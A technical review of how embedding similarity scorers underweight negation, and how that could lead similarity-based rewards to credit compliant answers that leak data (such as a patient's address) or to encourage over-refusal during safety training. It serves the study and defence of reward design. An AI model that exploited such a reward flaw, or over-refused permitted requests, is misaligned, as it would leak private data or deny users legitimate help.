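# Negation blindness in text similarity scores and what it means for rewards that train refusals

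## Similarity scores, refusals and rewards

Text similarity scorers are programs that rate how close two texts are in meaning. Researchers use them to grade machine translations, image captions and chatbot answers against a reference text, and some now use the scores to train language models. Many scorers suffer from negation blindness, which means their scores fall too little when a "not" reverses a sentence's meaning. This matters for safety training, in which models learn to refuse harmful requests, because a refusal and a harmful answer can share most of their words.

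Suppose someone asks a clinic's chatbot for the home address of a patient, Anna Weber. The developers have stored one refusal as the reference answer, and they compare whatever the model writes with it. The example below shows this refusal and two responses the model might give.

| | Text | Gives the address? |
|---|---|---|
| Reference refusal | I cannot give you the home address of the patient Anna Weber. | No |
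| Refusal in other words | Sorry, but medical records are confidential. | No |
| Compliant answer | I can give you the home address of the patient Anna Weber: 14 Mill Lane. | Yes |

For the clinic, the confidentiality notice is clearly closer to the reference, since it serves the same purpose and the compliant answer does the opposite. A similarity scorer that counts shared words reverses this order, because the compliant answer repeats eleven of the reference's twelve words in sequence and the notice repeats none. Up to the colon, the compliant answer and the reference form a minimal pair, meaning two texts that differ only in the feature under test, here "can" against "cannot".

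Real refusals do restate requests in this way. *LUNAR* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for removing selected facts from a trained model. Its sample output begins "I cannot determine the effective date of the contract" and then names both companies from the question. A generic reference such as "I can't help with that" would share much less with the compliant answer, so the size of the problem depends partly on the reference's wording.

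### How the scorers work

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that a program can compare texts by comparing their lists. BERT, the language model behind many scorers, uses 768 numbers in its standard version. Each list defines a direction, and cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two directions. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite.

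A sentence encoder turns a whole sentence or passage into one embedding. Each text is encoded separately before any comparison, so whatever "cannot" contributes has to be in the same embedding as the address, the patient and the name.

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) introduced a score of the same name that uses a separate embedding for every token (a word or a piece of one). For each token in the reference, the score finds the most similar token in the other text, then averages those similarities. It does the same in the other direction and combines the two averages. Each embedding depends on the surrounding words, so "cannot" can somewhat change the embeddings of "address" and the other words in its sentence. Still, almost every token in the clinic's reference has a close match in the compliant answer.

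Zhang and colleagues built the score to fix a fault much like the one in the clinic example. Given the reference "people like foreign cars", the older word-matching metrics BLEU and METEOR scored "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars". With embeddings, the paraphrase should score higher. Researchers use embeddings in training with the same hope. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) rewards a model for the cosine between its output and a reference text, so that a good paraphrase gets as much reward as a literal match.

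A scorer that doesn't penalize rewording may also fail to penalize an added "not". In an example from *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023), BLEURT-20, a related metric trained to predict quality ratings, gave 0.67 to a sentence that both paraphrased and negated its reference.

Zhang and colleagues found that BERTScore values occupy only part of the possible range from −1 to 1, so they rescaled the scores against the average for a million random sentence pairs. *Shaping Explanations* (2025), which uses cosine similarity to reward written explanations, also corrects for a baseline because explanations tend to score high against one another. To judge whether a score of 0.9 means that two texts are nearly identical, one has to compare it with the scores that the same scorer gives to true paraphrases and to unrelated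 texts.

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. An NLI model usually processes the two texts together, and negation is central to the task, since one "not" can turn entailment into contradiction. An NLI check could therefore help a similarity reward account for negation. *Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs* (2026) adds such a check to a cosine reward for models that answer questions about images. For refusals, though, this works only if the refusal and the compliant answer contradict each other, which they often do not.

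### Negating, contradicting and refusing

Negation turns an expression into one with an opposed meaning, as when "I can give" becomes "I cannot give". A sentence's polarity is whether it affirms or denies something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) warns against equating a negation with a denial. The sentence "If the patient has not agreed, ask the records office" contains a "not" but doesn't deny anything.

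*Finding Contradictions in Text* (de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning, 2008) defines two sentences as contradictory when they concern the same event and are extremely unlikely to be true at the same time. Sentences can contradict each other without a negation word, as "Anna Weber's only home is 14 Mill Lane" and "Anna Weber's only home is 3 Station Road" do. In the paper's collection of 131 contradictory pairs from news, Wikipedia and similar sources, mismatched numbers accounted for 29% and negation for under 18%.

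Refusing is an act that Caponetto (2023), in *The pragmatic structure of refusal*, analyses as a negative reply to something that left the hearer free to say yes or no, such as a request, an offer or an invitation. Refusing an offer of money, for example, halts a transaction. But someone who "refuses to accept" that Joe Biden won the 2020 election is making a rival claim, which Caponetto calls a rebuttal.

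In the clinic example, "I cannot give you Anna Weber's address" and "Anna Weber lives at 14 Mill Lane" can both be true, as they would be for a nurse who knows the address but may not disclose it. Neutral would therefore be a correct NLI label for the pair, even though only the second response discloses the address. The compliant answer in the table does contradict the reference, but only because it opens with "I can give you". Without those words, it would still disclose the address but no longer contradict the reference. Two refusals can also contradict each other. "I have no record of that address" and "I have the address on file but may not share it" cannot both be true of the same chatbot, yet neither discloses the address.

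Negation words are an imperfect sign of refusal, but a better one than contradiction. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and classified the responses only by what they delivered, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then answer anyway. Among the responses that withheld the requested content, 90% contained a phrase directly negating the requested action. The other 10% only implied the refusal, as in "Sorry, but medical records are confidential."

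Any method that looks for an explicit "no" has trouble with those indirect refusals. Under the labelling instructions in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), the label is the exact words in which a response declines, or an empty string if it never does. A response that lectures, redirects the user to other resources or offers a safer alternative without saying "no" therefore gets the same empty string as one that provides the requested content.

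The wording of refusals also changes over time. Li and colleagues found apologies in more than 90% of refusals from OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024, and in 0–4% by early 2026. Across their 16 models, 39% of refusals also gave a safer alternative. A stored one-line apology is therefore a poor match for many current refusals, which is a separate problem from negation blindness.

For safety, a response counts as a refusal if it withholds what the user asked for, with or without an explanation or a safe alternative. A response that provides it is compliant, even with a warning or an apology, as in "I'm sorry, I really shouldn't share this, but it is 14 Mill Lane." Harmfulness needs a separate label, as *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) shows with the question "How to kill a Python process?" (a Python process is a running computer program). Whether a model answers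 this question or wrongly refuses it, the response is harmless.

### Two comparisons a reward could make

A reward is the number that reinforcement learning trains a model to increase. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) describes the procedure as sampling many answers from the model and giving more weight to those that earn a high reward. For refusals, *AlphaAlign* (2025) sets the target as refusing every harmful input and giving a helpful answer to every benign one. A reward therefore has to discourage both answering harmful requests and over-refusal, which means refusing requests that deserved an answer.

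One option is to compare the response with a reference refusal and reward closeness. Shen and colleagues use this comparison as a measurement, not as a reward. Their "Refusal Quality" is the cosine between a model's output and a set of desirable refusal phrases. They also preferred cosine to a search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" when choosing which layer of the model to edit, because such a search can miss whether a response is coherent. If a reward of this type were negation-blind, a compliant answer that borrowed the reference's wording would earn credit meant for refusals. The clinic's model could then earn a high reward for a sentence that discloses the address.

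The alternative is to compare the response with a reference compliant answer, which is the text the model should withhold, and reward distance from it. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) use a similar comparison to measure leaks from models that have supposedly forgotten certain facts. They sample many responses to a question and compare each with the correct answer by word overlap, cosine similarity or NLI, counting a closer match as a worse leak. They then estimate how bad the worst of *k* samples will be.

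A scorer that misses negation would rate "I cannot give you the home address of the patient Anna Weber" as similar to a sentence that states the address, and would wrongly count the refusal as a leak. A reward based on that score would discourage refusals that name what they withhold, and might favour vague or irrelevant replies instead. This is a real problem, but a less serious one than disclosing private information.

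Cruder scores that don't use embeddings already make this kind of error. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) reports that ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, can give a high score to an answer that follows the reference's phrasing but gets the fact wrong. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), a keyword-based harm score gives 30 to a refusal containing "harmful", "illegal" and "address" (as in "I cannot address that request"), but 0 to a dangerous answer that avoids the listed words. These cases illustrate the error but don't prove that embedding scorers make it.

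On benign requests, unlike harmful ones, developers want the response to be close to a compliant answer. If a user asks for a clinic's opening hours, the refusal "I cannot tell you the clinic's opening hours" repeats most of the wording of a correct answer but omits the hours. A negation-blind reward would give this refusal partial credit and so encourage over-refusal.

A reward can also use both kinds of reference. At each training step, the method in *Where to Start Alignment?* (2025) draws one stored refusal sentence and one stored harmful sentence, and the reward is the score for the refusal minus the score for the harmful text. With similarity scores, such a subtraction would remove much of the credit for staying on topic. But if the two references differed only by a "not", a scorer that misses negation would produce two nearly equal scores, and the reward would be close to zero whether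 or not the model refused.

This argument assumes that scorers rate a refusal and a similarly worded compliant answer as nearly identical. Tests on negated sentences and on real refusals bear directly on that assumption. Even if it holds, a high score for the compliant answer does not necessarily undermine refusal training. Common training methods compare responses to the same prompt with one another, so a compliant answer that scores 0.90 does little damage if the refusals sampled beside it score 0.95. The reward becomes harmful when the compliant answer outscores the refusals that the model actually writes, as it would in the clinic example if the scorer followed the wording, and the model produces such answers often enough for the reward to reinforce them.

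## How the arithmetic of similarity hides a negation

A similarity score adds up contributions from all the words in two texts, and "not" is only one word. The more the texts otherwise have in common, the less a single "not" can lower their score. A toy model with invented embeddings shows the size of this effect, and measurements on real encoders show how reliable the toy model is.

### Cosine similarity in a toy model

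Let u and v be the embeddings of two texts, and let uₖ and vₖ be the numbers in position k of each list. Cosine similarity multiplies the two lists position by position, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of both embeddings:

cos(u, v) = Σₖ uₖvₖ / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

Here ‖u‖ is the length of u, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.

In the toy model, every distinct token has an embedding of length 1 that stands at right angles to the embedding of every other token. A text's embedding is the sum of its tokens' embeddings, with each distinct token counted once. Two different tokens then contribute 0 to the top of the formula and a shared token contributes 1, so the top simply counts the shared tokens. By Pythagoras, a text with *a* distinct tokens has length √a. If two texts have *a* and *b* distinct tokens and share *s* of them, their similarity is

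cos = s / √(a × b)

Adding one "not" to a text of *n* distinct tokens produces a text of *n* + 1 tokens that shares all *n* of the original tokens, so the cosine between the two is √(n/(n+1)). This is 0.926 for a text of 6 tokens and 0.995 for a text of 100. A paraphrase that keeps the meaning of the 6-token text but replaces two of its words shares 4 of the 6 tokens, so its cosine is 4/6, or 0.667. The toy model therefore gives the negation a much higher similarity score than the paraphrase.

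People do tend to write negations and paraphrases this way. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) audited software that uses cosine thresholds to check whether two instructions agree. Frias measured overlap as the number of shared tokens divided by the number of distinct tokens across both texts. Instructions had an overlap of about 0.72 with their natural reversals and about 0.06 with their faithful rewrites. For texts of equal length, those overlaps correspond to cosines of 0.84 and 0.11 in the toy model. Frias's texts are few and come from a single project, but the explanation is general, since reversing a sentence takes a word or two, whereas restating it in fresh words replaces nearly all of them.

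### Wording and length in refusals

The same formula applies to refusals. Suppose the clinic's reference answer is now "Sorry, I cannot share the home address and phone number of patient Anna Weber", which has 14 distinct tokens if each word counts as one token.

| Response | Distinct tokens | Shared with the reference | Toy cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant opening: "Certainly, here are the home address and phone number of patient Anna Weber:" | 13 | 10 | 0.74 |
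| The same opening, continued to 200 distinct tokens | 200 | 10 | 0.19 |
| Refusal: "I cannot share patient addresses." | 5 | 4 | 0.48 |
| Refusal: "Sorry, but medical records are confidential." | 6 | 1 | 0.11 |

The short compliant answer scores higher than both refusals. If it grows to 200 tokens by including the patient's full record, and adds no more words from the reference, it scores below the first refusal but still above the second. So in the toy model, a similarity reward doesn't always favour compliance. The danger is greatest when the harmful answer is short and restates the request, and when the model being trained words its refusals differently from the stored one.

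The reference's length also matters. If the clinic added 86 new tokens about its privacy rules to the reference, and the compliant opening shared none of them, that opening's score would fall from 0.74 to 0.28. Refusals that gave similar reasons would score higher. A bare one-line reference built from the user's request is the worst choice in this model, because a compliant answer could contain almost everything in it.

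### Where real encoders differ from the toy

Real token embeddings are not at right angles. *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (Korun, 2026) reports the average cosine between tokens' input embeddings, the vectors a model looks up before processing any context. The average is 0.415 for BERT, 0.268 for GPT-2 small, and only 0.012 for MiniLM, a compressed model.

Using BERT's figure for every pair of different tokens in the toy model raises all the scores. The score for a 6-token text and its negation rises from 0.926 to 0.99, the score for the paraphrase with two new words from 0.667 to 0.94, and the score for two 6-token texts with no words in common from 0 to 0.81. The order stays the same, but all three are now above 0.8. Finished sentence encoders can behave similarly. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, found that E5 encoders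 gave cosines between 0.6 and 1 to sentence pairs that people had rated almost entirely dissimilar.

The toy example treats "foreign" and "imported" as unrelated, but a good encoder gives them similar embeddings, which raises the paraphrase's score. If each of the two replacement words had a cosine of 0.8 with the word it replaced, and all other pairs stayed at right angles, the paraphrase would score 0.933, slightly above the negation's 0.926. If four of the six words were replaced by equally good synonyms, the paraphrase would score 0.867, again below the negation. A scorer can therefore pass a test with light paraphrases and fail one with heavier rewording, even though it handles "not" the same way in both.

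Context can also make a real model differ from the toy, in which "not" adds its own embedding and leaves the others unchanged. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) tested how closely real models fit this pattern by embedding two words separately, adding the results, and comparing the sum with the embedding of a phrase that contained both. The cosine was 0.99 for Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed embedding, and 0.79 for BERT. The text encoders of vision-language models, which embed captions and images so that the two can be compared, came close to Word2Vec. *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (2025) likewise found that sentence embeddings are partly sums of their components, with a consistent remainder that no sum explains. Because of that remainder, "not" could change a sentence's embedding more than adding a single token's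 embedding would, or less.

Frias's audit compared reversals of meaning with restatements that had the same word overlap. The reversal moved the embedding further in 29 of 36 comparisons, which suggests that most of the encoders were responding to the change in meaning and that differences in overlap had concealed this. But the encoder configuration used in the audited product did no better than chance at telling the two apart, and each comparison used only ten pairs of texts.

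The predicted effect of length also appears in real encoders. *How and where does CLIP process negation?* (2024) studied CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, and found that longer captions tended to be more similar to versions that differed only in a negation. As in the toy example, the paper's explanation is that one changed position is a smaller part of a longer text. But restricting the test to short captions did not meaningfully improve CLIP's accuracy, so length can't be the main reason for its errors.

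### BERTScore's precision, recall and F1

BERTScore matches texts token by token, but its averages dilute a negation in a similar way. Suppose the reference has m tokens r₁, r₂ and so on, and the model's response has q tokens c₁, c₂ and so on. Zhang and colleagues define three numbers:

Recall: R = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(rᵢ, cⱼ)

Precision: P = (1/q) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(rᵢ, cⱼ)

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Recall is the average over the reference's tokens, and precision is the average over the response's tokens. F1 is high only if both are high.

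The response "I can not give you the home address" differs from the reference "I can give you the home address" only by the word "not". If the seven repeated words match exactly and the closest match for "not" has a cosine of 0.5, recall is 1, because every reference token has a perfect match. Precision is (7 + 0.5)/8, or 0.9375, and F1 is 0.968. Even if the best match for "not" had a cosine of 0, F1 would be 0.933. Real scores would be somewhat lower, because "not" also changes the embeddings of the words around it, so the repeated words no longer match exactly.

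In refusal training the texts swap roles, because the sentence with "not" is the reference and the compliant answer is the response. Recall and precision therefore swap values, and F1 stays at 0.968. Precision is now exactly 1 because every word of the compliant answer has a perfect match in the refusal, so a reward based on precision alone would give this answer the maximum score.

Zhang and colleagues also offer an option that weights each token by −log of the fraction of reference sentences that contain it, so rare words count more. This helps when a rare word carries the meaning, but "not" is a common word. If every stored refusal contained "cannot", the fraction would be 1 and the weight of "cannot" would be 0. The score would then leave out the word that separates the refusals from compliant answers.

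Rescaling doesn't solve the problem either. It turns a score x into (x − b)/(1 − b), where b is the average score for random sentence pairs. With an illustrative b of 0.85, the negated sentence's score goes from 0.968 to 0.79 and a paraphrase's goes from 0.92 to 0.47. The gap widens, but the negation still ranks first because the formula applies the same subtraction and division to every score. Rescaling has no effect in training methods that subtract the average reward of a group of responses and divide by the group's standard deviation, because those steps cancel it.

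### Why training brings opposites together

The toy model's embeddings are assigned, but real models learn theirs from text, which gives opposites similar embeddings for a separate reason. Many methods rely on the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words in similar contexts have related meanings. This works well for "car" and "automobile", but opposites share contexts too. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) points out that "hot" and "cold" both fit into "the water is ...", so standard models place them close together.

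In *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction*, Nguyen, Schulte im Walde and Vu (2016) tested how well cosine similarity separates synonyms from opposites. They built word embeddings by counting which words occur near each other in a large web corpus, then ranked 300 pairs of synonymous adjectives and 300 pairs of opposites by cosine. On their measure, a perfect ranking would score 1 for synonyms and 0 for opposites. The scores were 0.56 and 0.46, so the ranking barely separated the two groups.

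For single words, some contexts do distinguish opposites, but an ordinary cosine gives them too little weight. In the corpus, "conception" occurs with "formal" and its synonyms but not with "informal", and "rumor" shows the reverse pattern. A word such as "issue" occurs with both, so it doesn't help distinguish them. When Nguyen and colleagues used lists of known synonyms and opposites to strengthen the informative contexts, the scores for adjectives improved to 0.75 and 0.36. *Intuitive Contrasting Map for Antonym Embeddings* (2020) reached a similar conclusion about more modern word embeddings, and recovered the distinction with a small labelled sample of word pairs.

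Korun describes the resulting geometry in 11 models. Opposites in the same cluster of tokens had cosines of 0.65 to 0.75 because they shared a subject, such as temperature. They differed along what Korun calls a polarity axis. The evidence for this axis is weak, because Korun fitted it to the same pairs of opposites it was meant to describe, and each model had only 3 to 11 clusters with enough pairs to attempt the fit.

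"Not" differs from "cold" because it can occur in a sentence about anything, so its effect on similarity depends on how training treats whole sentences. Many encoders learn by contrast. In each batch of examples, training pulls matching items together and pushes the others apart. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues, 2026) summarizes why this teaches CLIP little about negation. Captions such as "a dog not on the grass" are rare, and a batch that contains one seldom also contains "a dog on the grass", so training seldom has to separate the two. Matching on "dog" and "grass" is enough to get most examples right. The same reasoning should apply to text-only encoders that learn by contrast, unless their developers include negated sentences as examples to push apart.

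Human ratings of similarity can reinforce the habit. Developers often evaluate encoders on the Semantic Textual Similarity Benchmark, a collection of sentence pairs that crowd workers rated for closeness of meaning. Cao gives its scale, converted to run from 0 to 1:

| Rating | Relation between the two texts |
|---|---|
| 0 | On different topics |
| 0.2 | Not equivalent, but on the same topic |
| 0.4 | Not equivalent, but sharing some details |
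| 0.6 | Roughly equivalent, but important information differs or is missing |
| 0.8 | Mostly equivalent, but unimportant details differ |
| 1 | Completely equivalent |

The scale has no entry for contradiction. "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" are on the same topic but not equivalent, which suggests 0.2, but one could also say that they agree except for an important piece of information, which suggests 0.6. Cao objects that the scale rests mainly on topic and leaves out negation. On such a scale, a high score for a negated sentence is partly a correct answer to the question the raters were asked. The score becomes misleading when a developer uses it to measure whether two responses do the same thing.

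The benchmark also judges encoders by how well their scores correlate with the ratings over the whole collection. If the collection has few negated pairs, an encoder can do well without handling them. Cao argues that emphasizing topic is right for some purposes. Someone searching for documents about a drug's side effects would want to find a page that says it has none.

### Negation is in the embedding but barely affects the cosine

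A high score for a negated pair could mean that the encoder has lost the negation, or that the embedding contains it but cosine similarity gives it little weight. A better comparison might detect the negation in the second case, but no calculation on the finished embedding can recover it in the first.

SONAR is a multilingual encoder that turns a sentence into 1,024 numbers. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026) used it to compare versions of a long sentence from US regulations, which said that "additional funding may be available" for certain grants. Changing "may be" to "may very well be" gave a cosine of 0.96 with the original. Changing it to "may not be" gave 0.98, so the negation scored higher than a rewording that kept the meaning.

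The toy model comes close to these numbers. The sentence has 40 distinct words, so the model predicts a similarity of 0.99 when "not" is added and 0.98 when "very well" is added. A single sentence chosen to illustrate a problem doesn't show how common the problem is, and this one is long enough that adding "not" barely lowers the score.

Unusually, SONAR can also turn an embedding back into text, and Kersting and colleagues used this to check whether its embeddings preserve meaning. They embedded a sentence that called a restaurant's food terrible and its service slow, and another that called the food excellent and the service prompt. Decoding returned "terrible" from the first embedding and "excellent" from the second. Points between the two decoded to mixtures, such as excellent food with slow service. The embeddings therefore preserved which of two opposite adjectives a sentence used,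 but the check didn't test the word "not".

Karwa and Singh (2025), in *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings*, tested how three text models represent "not". They had a language model write 1,000 minimal pairs such as "The project is successful" and "The project is not successful". They averaged each sentence's token embeddings and trained a simple classifier to tell which sentence of a pair an embedding came from. Using only the most informative dimensions of the embedding, the classifier was right about 93% of the time for BERT and GPT-2 and 94% for MPNet, the model behind a popular sentence encoder. On a control set of unrelated sentence pairs, it was right 50–57% of the time.

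In BERT, 13 of the 768 positions carried especially strong information about negation. If all the numbers in a sentence's embedding were the same size and negation flipped the sign of only those 13, the cosine between the original and negated embeddings would still be 0.966, because cosine weights every position equally. A classifier can put most of its weight on the 13. Researchers have since tried re-weighting the positions before taking the cosine, among other repairs.

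Cosine can be a poor guide to an embedding's content even when negation isn't involved. In *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, Nastase and Merlo (2025) used four models to embed each sentence in three ways: as the average of its token embeddings, as the embedding of a special token that stands for the whole sentence, and as the embedding of a randomly chosen token. In the model Electra, the average and the special token were almost at right angles, so their cosine was near 0. Yet they did about equally well on tests of word forms, grammar and meaning, and a system trained to recognize sentence structure from one also worked on the other. In RoBERTa, the embeddings were close together but performed very differently. Nastase and Merlo conclude that linguistic information lies in weighted combinations of positions, which cosine doesn't reflect. Their results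 give reason not to assume that two embeddings with a cosine near 1 carry the same information, though the study wasn't about negation.

The most detailed analysis of negation, *Similarity Is Not Logic* (Alshehri, Yang and colleagues, 2026), examines CLIP. It subtracts the embedding of "X" from that of "not X" for many kinds of object. The average difference was 31% as long as the embedding itself, so adding "not" does change the embedding. The differences for any two objects had an average cosine of 0.62, which suggests that CLIP has something like a general "not" direction. Ranking images by this direction alone put an image without the object above one with it about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

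A shift of that size still leaves the two texts very close. Two embeddings of equal length that differ by 31% of that length have a cosine of 1 − 0.31²/2, or 0.95. Negation had a similarly small effect on CLIP's image searches. The image rankings for "a X" and "no X" had a correlation of 0.94, and a search for "no X" ranked an image without the object above one with it only 11% of the time. Alshehri and colleagues describe negation in CLIP as "encoded but not executed".

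They then split each query's embedding into a part explained by the plain object name and a remainder, and gave the remainder more weight. Accuracy on simple negations rose from 12% to about 66%. This is good evidence that underweighting was a large part of the problem, but 66% is not far above chance. Extra weight could not help with "neither A nor B" queries, because their remainder favoured images that contained both objects. The remainder also gave a clearer signal for "not a X" than for "no X", where it was barely better than guessing.

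Sammani and colleagues had a language model negate captions in varied wording, then trained a linear classifier to tell the originals from the negations. For three versions of CLIP, the classifier was at least 99% accurate at layer 4, partway through the text encoder. Negation was easier to detect in the middle layers than in the late ones, but a similarity score normally uses the encoder's final output, where negation is already harder to detect.

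Kuan and Lee (2026), in *The Sound of Absence*, are more pessimistic about models that match text with audio. These models gave "a sound of cat meowing" and "no cat meowing sound" similar embeddings. Kuan and Lee tried to correct this by subtracting a fifth of the absent sound's embedding from the caption's embedding. This helped the models choose between four descriptions of a recording, but hardly improved searches for recordings. They conclude that the flaw lies in the geometry of the embeddings and that only training with negated examples will fix it. Their results show that one simple correction fails, but not that the negation is missing from the embeddings, since CLIP's embeddings of "X" and "not X" are also close together and still differ in a consistent direction.

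All of these classifiers and directions detect that a sentence contains a negation, but not what it negates. "I cannot share the address" and "I can share the address, but not the phone number" both contain a negation, but only the first withholds the address. Giving more weight to a "not" direction could therefore help a scorer distinguish the first sentence from a compliant answer with otherwise the same wording, but it might not help with indirect refusals such as the confidentiality notice.

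## Negated-sentence tests of sentence embeddings and BERTScore

Researchers test a scorer for negation blindness by negating a sentence and checking how similar the scorer rates it to the original. That score means little on its own, so better tests compare it with the score for a paraphrase, an unrelated sentence or a harmless edit. The paraphrase comparison most resembles refusal training, where a refusal worded differently from the reference has to outscore a compliant answer that copies the reference's wording.

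### Cao's test of ten encoders

Cao took sentence pairs from a benchmark in which people had rated each pair for similarity, grouped the pairs by rating, and used a program to negate the first sentence of each pair. Cao then used eight recent encoders and two older ones to check whether the original first sentence had a higher cosine similarity with its negation or with the second sentence of the pair.

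Anschütz and colleagues originally wrote the program to produce training data. It finds the main verb and adds "not", so "I enjoyed it so much" becomes "I did not enjoy it so much". If the sentence already contains a negation, the program removes it, so "I have never been to Paris" becomes "I have been to Paris".

| Partner sentence | How often the negation scored higher than the partner |
|---|---|
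| Dissimilar to the original | 99.27% |
| Roughly similar | 51.57% |
| Close paraphrase | about 23% |

The 99.27% is not evidence of a fault. "The horse is not white" has more in common with "The horse is white" than a sentence about share prices does, so it should score higher. The result for roughly similar partners is hard to judge, because those sentences also differ from the original in some important way, and it isn't obvious which difference should count for more.

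Only the comparison with close paraphrases has a clear right answer. The paraphrase scored higher 77.25% of the time on average for the eight recent encoders, and 72.63% for the two older ones, so several years of progress in embeddings improved the result by less than five percentage points.

These encoders still do much better than word counting would. In the toy model, adding "not" to a sentence always leaves it more similar to the original than a paraphrase of the same length that replaces even one word. Real encoders score the paraphrase higher about three times in four. If the same rate held for refusals, a similarity reward would score the compliant answer above a reworded refusal in roughly one comparison out of four. The actual rate could be higher or lower, depending on how heavily the refusals are reworded.

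Cao also used SemAntoNeg, a multiple-choice test that combines negations with opposites. Given "I am innocent", an encoder should rate "I am not guilty" as closer than "I am guilty" or "I am not innocent". Shared wording favours the two wrong answers, so an encoder that relied on it would do worse than guessing, which is right 33.33% of the time. Three encoders built on large language models scored 55.03%, 58.52% and 81.78%. All three captured something of how "not" combines with an opposite, but the wide gap between them suggests that building an encoder on a large language model doesn't guarantee a good score.

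### Inserting "not" and inserting "the"

Cao's negations and paraphrases do not change the same number of words in the original sentence. Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026), in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, removed this difference by making two edits of equal size. One edit inserted "not" (or the Dutch "niet") before a randomly chosen word, and the other inserted an article such as "the". A good encoder should place the sentence with the extra article close to the original and the negated one further away.

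For each edit, they made as many as three versions of each sentence and computed the cosine between each version and the original. They then drew a smoothed curve of the cosines for each edit, which they call a Concept Separation Curve. The area shared by both curves gives an overlap between 0 and 1, where 0 means the encoder separated the two edits completely and 1 means it treated them alike.

The texts were 4,738 short Dutch descriptions of job skills (such as "giving orders"), 94 English survey questions, and about 2.6 million web sentences in each language. Some of the overlaps were:

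| Method | Dutch job skills | English survey questions | English web sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroNLP (Dutch) | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| LaBSE (multilingual) | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| TF-IDF (word counts) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| FastText (Dutch version) | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| RobBERT | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| MPNet | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

GroNLP separated the two edits almost perfectly on short Dutch phrases but hardly at all on English ones. LaBSE was the best method on all the English texts. RobBERT and MPNet barely separated the edits on any of the texts.

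Longer sentences made the task harder for the models that could do it. GroNLP's overlap was 0.09 on Dutch web sentences as short as the job skills and 0.29 on those of all lengths. LaBSE's overlap on English web sentences was 0.36 for the short ones and 0.56 for all lengths. This fits the toy model, in which one added word changes a long text less than a short one.

The TF-IDF results suggest caution in interpreting a low overlap. TF-IDF counts words, gives rare ones more weight, and ignores word order and meaning, but it separated the edits better than FastText, RobBERT and MPNet did on the job skills and the survey questions. This is probably because "not" is rarer in those texts than "the", so adding it changes the weighted counts more. An encoder could also produce a low overlap because "not" is rare, without representing how it changes the meaning of a sentence.

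The overlap also doesn't show which edit moved the embedding further. On the Dutch job skills, the FastText embeddings of the negated phrases were closer to the originals than those of the phrases with an extra article, even though negation changes the meaning more. The random insertions also make many of the edited texts ungrammatical, as in "giving not orders".

MPNet gave the strangest results, with some cosines close to −1 after a single word was added. Keuren and colleagues suggest that the model reacts more to the positions of words than to their meaning. But Anschütz and colleagues found that, in all-mpnet-base-v2, a popular sentence encoder built on MPNet, a wrong article or preposition barely lowered the cosines while a negation lowered them noticeably. The two studies may have used differently trained versions of the model or computed the embeddings differently. Until someone explains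 the discrepancy, the high overlaps for MPNet are weak evidence about sentence encoders in general.

### Reversals and rewrites with equal word overlap

Frias controlled for wording more strictly by matching word overlap. One measure was AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen paraphrase scores above a randomly chosen reversal. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect scorer gives 1.

Several widely used encoders did well. At a word overlap of about 0.72, bge scored 0.90 and 0.79 on Frias's two tasks, and mxbai scored about 0.90 and 0.82. On the first task, versions of E5 scored 0.85–0.87 and gte scored about 0.82. These figures are uncertain because the number of texts was small. The 95% confidence interval for bge's 0.90 runs from 0.73 to 1, and only 8 of the 18 results were clearly better than guessing.

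The same encoders failed when Frias compared texts as people naturally write them, with reversals that kept most of the wording and faithful rewrites that kept almost none. In 13 of 18 combinations of encoder and task, the AUROC was exactly 0, which means every reversal scored above every faithful rewrite. The highest AUROC was 0.04.

Cao's paraphrases scored as more similar to the original than the negated sentence did about three times in four, whereas Frias's rewrites almost never did. Cao's paraphrases probably shared far more words with the originals than Frias's rewrites did. If that explains the gap, a similarity reward's reliability depends on how closely the model's refusals match the wording of the stored one. A refusal such as "Sorry, but medical records are confidential" is more like Frias's rewrites than like a light paraphrase.

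The product that Frias audited raised an alarm if the cosine between an instruction and its rewrite fell below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it raised no alarms. The lowest cosine was 0.832. One rewrite changed "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" to an instruction to administer the drug, and its cosine with the original was 0.96.

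A stricter threshold would not have solved the problem, because the 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993, within the range of the harmful ones. Even when Frias tuned the threshold on the test data, it correctly classified only 57% of one set of texts and 55% of the other, averaged over the two kinds of rewrite. The mxbai encoder, which had done well in the matched comparison, did no better than chance on these texts when it replaced the product's encoder.

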